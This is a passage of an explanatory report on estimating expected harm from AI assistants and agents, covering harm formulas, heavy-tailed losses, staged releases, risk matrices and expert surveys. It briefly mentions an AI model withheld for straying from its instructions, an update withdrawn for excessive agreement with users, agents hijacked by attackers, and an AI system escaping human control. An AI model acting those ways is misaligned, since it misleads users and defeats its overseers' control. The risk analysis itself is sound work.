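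- average probability = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1.99 in a million
- average severity = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49
- expected harm = 50 million × 1.99 in a million × 1.49 ≈ 148 a year

The true total is 49.5 + 2,500, or about 2,550, which is 17 times as much. Both averages are correct. The error comes from multiplying them, which treats probability and severity as unrelated when the people most likely to suffer harm also suffer the worst harm. In general,

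average of (p × s) = average p × average s + covariance of p and s

where the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. Here it makes up 94% of the total.

This is wrong-way risk, meaning that severity is highest where harm is most likely. A bank faces it when a customer owes the most just as they become least able to pay. Differences in exposure can make the error worse. If the probabilities in the table apply to a fixed number of messages, and vulnerable users send ten times as many messages as everyone else, the true harm is 155 times the product of the three averages. The product of averages can also be too high, as when a developer gives vulnerable users so much extra protection that they become the least likely to suffer harm.

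The remedy is to estimate each group separately and add the results. Two groups are enough in the example, and separating them also shows where safeguards matter. Halving the probability for the vulnerable 1% would remove 49% of the harm, while halving it for everyone else would remove 1%. However, the vulnerable 1% are hard to identify. Age and location are easy to record but may predict vulnerability poorly, and relying on signs in the conversations would again produce false alarms.

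### What an agent can reach

Exposure to an AI agent depends on how many steps the agent takes and what it can access at each one, so the number of messages is a poor measure of it. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, check a user's email and calendar without waiting for a prompt, and with permission they can sign in to the user's accounts on other websites.

The formula that Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, adapted from the Basel rules for bank loans takes both into account:

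expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

A longer task has a higher chance of at least one harmful action. If each of T steps has the same hazard h, meaning the chance of a harmful action at that step, Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives this chance as 1 − (1 − h)^T. If the chance over T steps is P, the chance over 2T steps is 1 − (1 − P)², or 2P − P², which is always less than double. Nagaraj and Lee contradict their formula when they write that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when h is small.

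In the simulation, a normal session has 12 steps and a 0.4% hazard of financial harm per step, so P, the chance of such harm during the session, is 4.7%. With 24 steps, P would be 9.2%. A long task can be disproportionately dangerous only if the hazard per step rises along the way, for example because the agent gains access to more systems. If the hazard doubled to 0.8% for the last 12 of the 24 steps, P would be 13.5%, nearly three times as high as for the 12-step session. Testers therefore need to measure the hazard late in long tasks as well as at the start.

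Severity depends on how much of the damage someone can undo:

severity = size of the damage × (1 − chance of detecting it in time × chance of repairing it once detected)

If the user notices 80% of an agent's mistakes in time and can repair 90% of those, 28% of the damage remains. If a mistake leaks a customer list or makes an irrevocable payment, no repair is possible and all of the damage remains.

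Blast radius is the number of accounts, records, systems or dollars that an action can reach. Nagaraj and Lee argue for measuring it under stress, as banks do with unused credit. Suppose a customer owes $40,000 on a $100,000 credit line. Customers in trouble tend to borrow more before they default, so the bank might count half of the unused $60,000 and put its exposure at $70,000. An agent's equivalent of unused credit is its dormant permissions, which it holds but does not normally use. For example, an assistant's agent might work with a user's 400 email contacts but also be able to open a shared drive with 5,000 customer records. An ordinary mistake would affect up to 400 people, while an attacker who hijacked the agent could reach 5,400.

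It makes more sense to estimate ordinary mistakes and attacks separately. Using the larger number for every scenario would exaggerate the harm from mistakes, and using the smaller one would miss most of the harm from attacks. An attack also changes the other factors. In the simulation, it raises the hazard per step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25% and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. All three factors worsen together, which is wrong-way risk. Attacks hit only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

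This formula handles reach and reversibility better than the Fermi method does, but less data supports it. Nagaraj and Lee say calibrating it to real deployments is an open problem.

### Reducing exposure

A developer can reduce exposure without improving the model. OpenAI first offered dots only on its Pro plan and some business plans, and left out the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It later extended them to those regions and to the cheaper Plus plan. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so most still cannot use a dot. Default settings also affect exposure. OpenAI switches dots on automatically for its Enterprise customers, which exposes organisations that never chose to turn them on.

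The benefit of a staged release depends on how quickly the developer reacts. Suppose a faulty update makes one reply in 10,000 harmful, and the developer notices after 500 harmful replies. The developer then needs some hours to find the cause and return to the previous version.

| Release | Time until someone notices | Harmful replies before that | Harmful replies during a 6-hour rollback | During a 1-hour rollback |
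|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 14 minutes | 500 | 12,500 | 2,083 |
| 1% of users | 1 day | 500 | 125 | 21 |

In this example, staging prevents most of the harm that would occur while the developer is responding. A fast rollback does the same, so it is most useful to a developer that releases to everyone at once. Staging doesn't reduce the harm before detection, because fewer users take longer to produce 500 cases. For harm C, the faulty update that reaches every account on the same morning, a 1% stage would limit the damage to 500,000 accounts instead of 50 million.

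A small stage gives little protection against very rare failures. At 1% of traffic, a failure that occurs once in a billion messages would appear about once every 200 days, long after most developers would have moved to full release. A stage can also understate the harm per user, which would look 51 times smaller than after full release if the first stage included only people from the safer group in the earlier table.

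Access limits work best when they exclude the people who cause or suffer the harm. Cutting the assistant's users by 90% at random would cut harm A by about 90%. Harm B might fall less, because criminals have a strong reason to get around the limit. If 150 of the 200 groups still obtained accounts, successful attacks would fall from 20 a year to 15. Identity checks aimed at those groups could achieve more than a much larger cut in ordinary users. A developer can also keep a model from the public entirely. TVN24 reports that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model strayed too often from its instructions.

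For agents, removing dormant permissions is often the easiest measure, since nobody is using them. In the shared drive example, it would cut the number of people an attacker could reach from 5,400 to 400. Limits on how many actions an agent can take per hour give people time to notice a mistake.

Nagaraj and Lee go further. Assuming that human review cannot stop an irreversible action, they prove that detection and roll-back can never be enough against irreversible harm, so the developer has to make the action impossible. The assumption is true of review after the action, but users can also review an action beforehand. According to Mediasat, a dot can pay for something only after the user confirms the payment. Such a check can stop an irreversible action if users read what they are confirming.

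Rollback has a similar limit. Landymore recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, after critics found it too eager to agree with users. Withdrawing an update prevents further replies of that kind, but it doesn't reverse decisions people have already made on the model's advice or recover money an agent has already sent.

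## Estimating severity when a few events dominate

The estimate for harm B so far is 20 successful attacks a year. Converting it to dollars also requires the average loss per attack, which is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on very large attacks, which are so rare that ten years of records will usually contain none.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto first used to describe incomes. It needs only a minimum loss, m, and a tail index, α, which sets how fast large losses become rare:

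P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Suppose that each successful attack in harm B costs at least $1 million and that the tail index is 1.2. An attack that costs at least ten times as much is then 10^1.2, or about 16, times rarer. Half of all attacks cost less than $1.8 million, but the mean is much higher:

mean = m × α ÷ (α − 1) = $1 million × 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = $6 million

With 20 attacks a year, the expected harm is $120 million a year. It divides by size of attack as follows:

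| Loss per attack | How often | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 19 a year | $44 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.2 a year | $28 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | once in 13 years | $18 million |
| more than $1 billion | once in 200 years | $30 million |

Attacks that cost more than $1 billion happen about once in 200 years, but they account for a quarter of the expected harm. A loss above $83 million happens once a decade on average, so the largest loss in a typical decade is near that size. In 95% of decades no attack costs more than $1 billion, and an analyst who correctly averaged the losses from such a decade would get about $4.5 million on average, instead of the true mean of $6 million.

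The result also depends strongly on the tail index:

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Expected harm per year | Attacks over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | $40 million | once in 50,000 years |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | $60 million | once in 1,600 years |
| 1.2 | $1.8 million | $6 million | $120 million | once in 200 years |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million | $420 million | once in 71 years |
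| 0.9 | $2.2 million | infinite | infinite | once in 25 years |

The median hardly changes from row to row, so ordinary attacks reveal very little about the mean.

The mean is infinite at an index of 1 or below because the expected harm from successive size bands adds up without limit. At 1.2, each tenfold band of losses adds 37% less expected harm than the band below it, as in the fall from $44 million to $28 million to $18 million. At 1, every band adds the same amount, and at 0.9, each band adds 26% more than the last, so in both cases the total never stops growing. Each attack still causes a finite loss, but the average over a growing number of years would keep drifting upwards as larger attacks arrived and would never settle.

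In reality no attack can destroy more than the world contains, so the true mean is finite. To calculate it, an analyst has to choose the largest possible loss, C. If no loss can exceed C and the index is below 1, then

mean ≈ m × α ÷ (1 − α) × ((C ÷ m)^(1 − α) − 1)

At an index of 0.9, a cap of $1 trillion gives a mean of about $27 million, and a cap of $10 trillion gives $36 million. The choice of cap therefore changes the estimate for harm B by $185 million a year, and nobody has measured the right cap. (If the analyst instead counts every larger loss as equal to the cap, as an insurer with a policy limit would, the means are $31 million and $41 million.) Even $10 trillion may not be too high for some kinds of disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, cites an estimate of roughly $20 trillion for US losses from COVID-19.

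The cap also matters when the index is slightly above 1. At 1.05, half of the $21 million mean comes from attacks that cost more than $1 trillion, which would happen about once in 100,000 years. Ruling out such attacks lowers the mean to about $10.5 million. At 1.2, the same cap lowers the mean only from $6 million to $5.6 million.

### Evidence from cyber losses

Real cyber losses are the closest counterpart to harm B. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tested whether the sizes of large cyber events follow a power law, the general name for a distribution with a Pareto-like tail. They used Google's Gemini, an AI model, to sort insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024 into one-off losses and losses from a shared event, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. This produced more than 150 events with at least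 two victims each. The researchers hand-checked 300 of the claims linked to shared events and found four errors.

Insurance claims don't show the full economic loss, because policies have deductibles and limits. The researchers therefore measured an event's size by the number of insured organisations that claimed, adjusted for how many claims the data included from each year. Their best fit was a power law with an exponent of 1.74, which describes how common events of a given size are. The tail index describes how common events above a given size are, and it is one lower, at 0.74. Mistaking the exponent for the tail index would make the mean event size appear finite, when it is infinite unless there is a cap. With a tail index of 0.74, events with at least ten times as many victims are only about 5.5 times rarer.

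The researchers generated artificial data from the fitted power law and found that these often fitted a power law no better than the real data did. This shows only that a power law is plausible. Two alternatives, a lognormal distribution and a power law that fades out at very large sizes, fitted slightly better, though not by enough to rule out the plain power law. Both alternatives have a finite mean, so the data do not settle whether the mean is finite, which is the question that matters most for expected harm. Henderson and colleagues continued with the plain power law because they wanted to explore the worst case.

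They then extrapolated from the largest event in their data, a 2023 breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit, which they estimated cost $2 billion. An event 100 times as large, at $200 billion, would happen every 206 years on average. A power law has no upper bound, so although they call this one, the same fits give a $2 trillion event every 906 years. The rarest events carry the most expected harm. Multiplying size by frequency gives about $0.5 billion a year for events the size of MOVEit, $1 billion for events 100 times as large and $2.2 billion for events 1,000 times as large.

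The 206-year estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across repeated fits. It may also make the event look too rare, because it is an average of return periods. If one fit gives 50 years and another gives 350, the average is 200 years, but averaging their yearly probabilities gives a return period of about 88 years.

The number of victims is also an imperfect measure of dollar losses. If ten times as many victims meant only five times the loss, the tail index for dollars would be about 1.06 instead of 0.74, and the mean loss would be finite. Henderson and colleagues mention two reasons why losses might grow more slowly than the number of victims. The cost per record falls in larger data breaches, and companies that hear of an attack can protect themselves. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, some companies switched off their computers by hand as the news spread.

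Even the cost of a single well-known event is uncertain. Henderson and colleagues use loss data that put the CrowdStrike outage at $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. A tenfold disagreement about one of the largest events in a dataset could easily change the index.

For harm B, these data are a fairly good guide to how bad an attack can get, because once criminals are inside a company's network, the cost of stolen data or lost business doesn't depend much on whether an AI helped them get in. But the dataset leaves out attacks with a single victim, which could be most of the 20 a year. It also ends in 2024, before models could find and exploit software flaws on their own. If such models let one group attack many companies at once, future losses could have a heavier tail than past ones.

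### Epidemics and wars

Data on past epidemics are relevant to another scenario, in which someone uses an AI system to help make a pathogen. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people. They estimated a tail index of about 0.6 for the number of deaths. They capped deaths at the world population, which gives a finite mean.

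The obvious weakness in the data is that death counts for ancient and medieval plagues are often guesses by chroniclers or later historians. Cirillo and Taleb varied the counts and still found a very heavy tail, so the finding doesn't depend on exact counts. But plagues before modern medicine may be a poor guide to the next pandemic. Vaccines and surveillance might make the tail thinner, and air travel or deliberate design might make it heavier. The data also show only how bad an epidemic gets once it has started, not how often an AI system would help to start one.

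In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and estimated a tail index of about 0.53 for battle deaths. Scholars disagree about whether the past still applies. There have been few very large wars since 1945, which some scholars take as a lasting change. Clauset calculated that this peace would have to continue for at least another 100 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck.

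Wars are a poor model for most harms from a chat assistant, because their size depends on whether governments decide to escalate, and a data theft involves no comparable decision. War data is more relevant to AI systems in military command, where a mistake could start or widen a conflict. Both datasets still show that where harm can spread from one victim to the next, a tail index below 1 is common enough that analysts should check whether the mean is finite before assuming it is.

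### What AI incidents show so far

Data on AI harms are scarce. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack the frequency and severity data they need to set any price.

Trout and colleagues report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, tried to measure the frequency of AI incidents. The company built an index of incidents from incident databases, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, and an index of use from message counts and spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so incidents grew about fourfold in total and use about twentyfold. The number of incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, even though the total number rose. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too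 noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions, and that the incident index combines very different kinds of incident.

The same study finds that the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. Its 2022 example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. Its 2025 example is a lawsuit alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

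When the number of incidents quadruples, the largest loss will usually be bigger even if the distribution stays the same, so larger records alone don't show that the tail is getting heavier. With a tail index of 1.2, the largest loss would be about 3.2 times as large (4^(1/1.2)). The rise from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far greater, so severity probably is increasing. But the study's examples were chosen to illustrate the trend, some of the amounts are claims or predictions rather than payments, and there are too few examples to estimate a tail index.

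### Fitting only the largest losses

Murray and colleagues warn that their method, which produced the nine cybercrime models, probably understates the total risk when losses have heavy tails. Their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary between attacks. The distributions the team fits to these ranges also have a fixed maximum, so the simulation cannot produce a larger loss.

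Harm B shows how inaccurate such a method can be. Suppose an estimator gives $1 million as both the lowest and the most likely loss, and $12 million as the highest, because only one attack in 20 costs more. The team's formula for the mean, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, gives $2.8 million, less than half of the true $6 million. If the estimator instead gave $46 million as the highest loss, which one attack in 100 exceeds, the formula would give $8.5 million. The result depends on which percentile the estimator treats as the highest loss. Murray and colleagues advise modelling the tail separately.

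The standard way to do this with data is the peaks-over-threshold method, which ignores ordinary losses and fits a curve only to the large ones:

1. Choose a threshold, u, that ordinary losses do not reach.
2. Count how many losses a year exceed it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to those losses:

   P(loss > y, given loss > u) = (1 + ξ × (y − u) ÷ β)^(−1/ξ)

4. Multiply the yearly count by this probability to get the number of losses above any larger amount y.

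Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ. Like the Gumbel-tail method for rare model behaviour, this method is based on extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow this curve, whatever the distribution of smaller losses.

For harm B with a threshold of $10 million, ξ is 0.83 and β is $8.3 million. About 1.3 attacks a year exceed the threshold, and 6.3% of those cost more than $100 million. Multiplying the two gives one attack above $100 million every 13 years, which agrees with the original distribution.

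In practice, the analyst knows only the losses, and must choose a threshold and estimate the tail index from them. If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses distort the curve, and if it is too high, too few losses remain. Suppose the threshold is $10 million and five attacks have exceeded it, with losses of $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $150 million. A common estimate of the tail index divides the number of losses by the sum of ln(loss ÷ threshold), which gives 5 ÷ 5.38 ≈ 0.93. Leaving out the largest attack raises the estimate to 4 ÷ 2.67 ≈ 1.5, which changes the fitted mean from infinite to three times the threshold.

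Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to show from theory that AI losses should follow a generalised Pareto distribution. In this account, an AI system stays safe until some quantity, such as its computing resources, passes a critical point, and then jumps to a harmful state. But the derivation contradicts itself, because it starts from the assumption that the distance past the critical point shrinks towards zero as losses grow and ends with a formula in which that distance increases. The case for using the method on AI losses therefore rests on the general theory of extremes and on whatever loss data an analyst can find.

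### Borrowing a distribution

When there is no AI loss data to fit, an analyst can borrow a loss distribution from a similar activity. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a lookalike distribution and describes two ways to adapt it.

One is to keep the known distribution for most cases and add a small chance, ε, of an extreme failure from a heavy-tailed distribution. For harm B, suppose that attacks without AI cost $3 million on average. The analyst assumes that 99% of AI-assisted attacks will look the same, while 1% will follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100 million and an index of 1.2, which has a mean of $600 million. Then

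mean loss = 0.99 × $3 million + 0.01 × $600 million ≈ $9 million

and the expected harm is about $180 million a year. The rare attacks account for two thirds of it. If the analyst guessed 0.5% instead of 1%, the mean would be $6 million. The borrowed data determine the part of the estimate that matters less, and the guess determines the rest.

The other way is to start with the old distribution unchanged, refit it as AI data arrive, and switch to a heavier-tailed one if the fit becomes poor. This works well for ordinary losses, which soon supply plenty of data, but badly for the tail. If 1% of attacks are extreme, a year with 20 attacks has an 82% chance of including no extreme ones. By the rule of three, it would take 300 attacks without an extreme loss to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. At that rate, harm B would take 15 years to produce 300 attacks, and by then the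 AI systems and defences would be very different.

Perrier illustrates the approach with an invented delivery business that uses AI for forecasting, warehouse work and transport. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages cut the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63 units. In a second simulation, which modelled breakdowns as moves between working and failed states, full use of AI made both the average and the worst outcomes worse. The heavier tails come from the simulations' assumptions, so neither result is evidence about real AI systems, but the first shows that ordinary performance can improve while the worst outcomes become more severe.

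### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

A lookalike still depends on something that has already happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to estimate losses from events that have not. They divide disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. The aim is to move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and then to put numbers on them. Each round has the following steps:

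1. A team writes a detailed story of one disaster, including who does what, where and in what order.
2. Separate insurance underwriters estimate the chance of the event in a given period, and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any real disasters that occur in the meantime.
4. The organisers add up frequency × average loss over all the observed and imagined events, publish the result and begin another story.

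In one of their examples, a terrorist gets an AI system to suggest a nerve agent that is cheap to make from common ingredients. The terrorist makes five vials in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, which then carry 5,000 people. This level of detail gives underwriters much more to work with than a question about "AI-enabled terrorism" would, because it involves quantities they understand, such as the number of people exposed, medical costs and days of closure.

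To see how the results could fit with a Pareto estimate, suppose a scenario for harm B in which criminals use the assistant to disable a company that runs payrolls for thousands of employers. The underwriters put the loss at $20 billion and the frequency at once in 500 years, an expected loss of $40 million a year. Adding this to the $120 million from the Pareto distribution would probably count some harm twice, because that distribution already includes attacks above $20 billion. But the distribution puts the frequency of all such attacks together at about once in 7,200 years, so the underwriters consider this one attack about 14 times as likely as all of them combined. Either they know of a weakness that past losses do not reflect, or the scenario has made them too pessimistic. The analyst should find out which before choosing a number.

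Carpenter and colleagues also prove that an analyst who relies on history alone will underestimate the risk by the expected harm of the imagined events the analyst misses. The proof depends on two large assumptions. The first is that the average loss is finite, which excludes cases like harm B with an index of 0.9. The second is that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate frightening stories, the process could overestimate the risk. The researchers hope to limit this exaggeration by keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, and by making each story specific enough to reveal implausible steps. But each added detail may also make a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable.

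*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a working precedent, an exercise that the US Treasury runs as part of its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the programme after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when insurers had little idea how to price terrorism. Each year the Treasury publishes a description of one imaginary attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond.

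In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia at about the same time as malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. Insurers then work out property damage, lost business and disability claims. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI.

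The proposal seems well worth trying at that price, but the terrorism exercise supports only part of it. Insurers in that exercise estimate the loss from an attack that the Treasury tells them to assume, so they don't have to estimate how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* also asks underwriters for the probability, which is harder to estimate. The exercise also covers only insured losses, which can be much smaller than the total harm. Trout and colleagues report that many insurers are now excluding AI risks from their policies. Unless the questions also covered uninsured losses, the estimated cost of an AI disaster could fall simply because insurers had stopped covering it.

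Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that a terrorist attack has a location, while an AI disaster could be global and make further disasters more likely. One scenario a year would cover very few of the possibilities. Nobody can check the estimates against real losses unless the imagined events happen.

### When no precedent fits

All of these methods face the objection that AI harms may have no valid historical analogue. Carpenter and colleagues discuss one form of this objection, which Taleb named the Lucretius problem: people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. A Pareto tail avoids this error because it extends beyond the largest past loss, but it still assumes that future losses will come from the same process as past ones. Trout and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI agents, because the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling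 about every four months. Loss records from even two years ago come from much less capable systems.

The objection weakens estimates of frequency more than estimates of severity. Carpenter and colleagues point out that even a new kind of AI disaster would often end in damage that insurers already know, such as a hospital without its records or a city without power. An estimate of what a week without power costs is still useful if an AI system causes the blackout. But past blackouts provide little evidence of how often an AI system might cause one.

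Severity estimates become unreliable when AI changes how far the damage spreads. A criminal group with a few skilled people can attack only so many companies at once, and past losses reflect that limit. If AI agents remove it, the cost per company may stay the same while the number of companies per attack rises. An analyst can take the cost per company from past attacks and estimate the number of companies separately. If an ordinary attack costs one company $3 million, and an automated one could reach 2,000 similar companies before defenders respond, the loss could be $6 billion. This assumes that the cost per company stays the same when all of them need help in the same week.

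Hardly any other events are similar enough to an AI system escaping human control to help estimate its severity. Wars and epidemics resemble it only in that they can spread and are hard to stop, so a tail index taken from either would give a precise-looking number with almost no support. It is more honest to describe a few specific scenarios, give a wide range of losses for each, and state the cap. These scenarios should stay separate from the $120 million a year for harm B, because a single guess about a multi-trillion-dollar loss could outweigh everything else in the total.

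## Combining the factors into one estimate

Harm A costs $36.5 million in an average year and harm B costs $120 million, so their combined expected harm is $156.5 million a year. Averages can be added like this even when one harm makes the other more likely. But the sum doesn't show what a typical year would cost or how likely a disastrous one is. Many organisations combine probability and severity on a coloured grid, so they never calculate such a sum.

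### Risk matrices

A risk matrix has bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. The UK government uses a matrix in its National Risk Register to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. The method is quick and easy to explain because an assessor only has to choose a row and a column.

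*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) proves that a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each at 0.5. The cell where both are low is green, the cell where both are high is red, and the other two are yellow.

| Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | green |
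| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | yellow |

The green risk is more than three times as large as the yellow one. Moving the borders between cells doesn't solve the problem, because they are always horizontal and vertical lines. Points with the same expected harm lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since a higher probability has to go with a lower severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a step-by-step account of the proof, points out that such borders can never follow the curve, so risks of equal size will sometimes get different colours.

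The errors get worse when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare, which is the usual pattern. Suppose that every risk on the same grid has a probability equal to 0.75 minus its severity. The green cell then contains only risks with a product between 0.125 and 0.14, while every yellow risk has a product below 0.125. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because anyone who uses one to pick the larger of a green and a yellow risk will be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

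*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the 10-pound spill gets the higher risk rating. But the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. A risk matrix could underrate Harm A in the same way. Each $20,000 loss looks minor beside a $50 million loss that happens once a decade, but together the smaller losses cost seven times as much per year.

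Cox also worked out which colourings avoid the worst mistakes. He required every red risk to be larger than every green one, and a yellow cell to lie between green and red wherever probability and severity rise together. He also wanted equal risks to share a colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets these conditions, with green along the bottom row and left-hand column, red in the top right corner and yellow elsewhere. The bottom row is the lowest band of probability, so this matrix colours every event in that band green, however many people the event would kill. That makes it a poor tool for rare AI catastrophes.

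Bands that each span a factor of ten reduce some of these problems. Suppose the bands on each side are numbered from 1 to 5, and a risk's score is the sum of its two numbers. A risk that scores at least two higher than another is certain to have larger expected harm. Smaller differences may be misleading, because a single cell covers a hundredfold range of expected harm. Wisakanto and colleagues defend such wide bands for new or rare events, which have too little historical data for a precise probability to be realistic.

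Some methods multiply the two band numbers instead of adding them. Krisper criticises this because the numbers only rank the bands. With tenfold bands, a risk in severity band 5 and probability band 1 has about the same expected harm as a risk in band 3 for both. Multiplication scores them 5 and 9, so the rare disaster looks much smaller than the other risk.

How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The more frequent infections were much milder, which is the pattern Cox warned about. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, though its low category covered a thousandfold range. It misclassified risks only after the researchers added artificial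 data points. The test was fairly easy, however, because none of the real infections was a high risk. The researchers recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

A risk matrix seems good enough for sorting a long list into risks that need a proper estimate and risks that can wait, but it can't produce a total. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning from an international standard that users cannot say how many low risks equal a medium one.

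### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

A better way to use severity bands is to estimate how likely each one is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other experts' answers. The study had 272 participants and ran from September to November 2025.

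From a list of 24 AI risks, each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The third level, "substantial", included losses of $1 million to $100 million. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that has no price, such as the global collapse of democracy.

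The experts answered once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Mean severity level (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
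| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and with precautions, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

These percentages are very high, and the choice of experts may partly explain them. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and each answered only on their own subjects. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The figures also cover AI worldwide, so they can't serve as an estimate for one company's deployment.

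The mean severity level leaves out most of the information in the experts' answers. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on level 3, while another puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5. Both have a mean of 3, but the first expects a loss of up to $100 million, while the second sees an even chance of a catastrophe. In the table, false information has a mean almost as high as that of dangerous capabilities, although its chance of catastrophe is only about 60% as large.

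Averaging across experts hides their disagreements. A mean of 20% could come from a panel that agrees on 20%, or from one where a fifth of the members are certain of a catastrophe and the rest rule it out. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's mean, and individual answers varied far more than that.

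The top level also has no ceiling, so a loss of $100 billion and one of $10 trillion count the same. If losses have a heavy tail, most of the expected harm could come from differences in size within that level. A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level, because the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion after a pilot test and left a gap below it.

Combining the 18 large risks into an overall chance of catastrophe requires knowing how correlated they are. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the same events would cause all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The researchers did not ask about this, but they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

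MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots each risk as a point on a chart, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. Expected severity already depends on likelihood, so the chart partly counts likelihood twice. The site also offers the full distributions, which are a better guide.

### A random number of losses of random size

Harms A and B need no bands, because each already has a frequency and an average loss. The standard way to turn these into a distribution for a whole year is a compound model, in which both the number of losses and the size of each one are random:

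total loss in a year = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N is the number of losses and each X is the size of one loss. If losses happen independently at a steady average rate, N follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 20 attacks a year, about 95% of years have between 12 and 29. The mean total is the mean number of losses times the mean size, so the compound model gives the same expected harm as the basic product, but it also shows how much the total varies around that mean.

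For harm A, there is very little variation. Suppose the individual losses have a standard deviation of $40,000 around their mean of $20,000. For a Poisson number of losses, the variance of the total is the average number times the average squared loss:

- average squared loss = 20,000² + 40,000² = 2 billion
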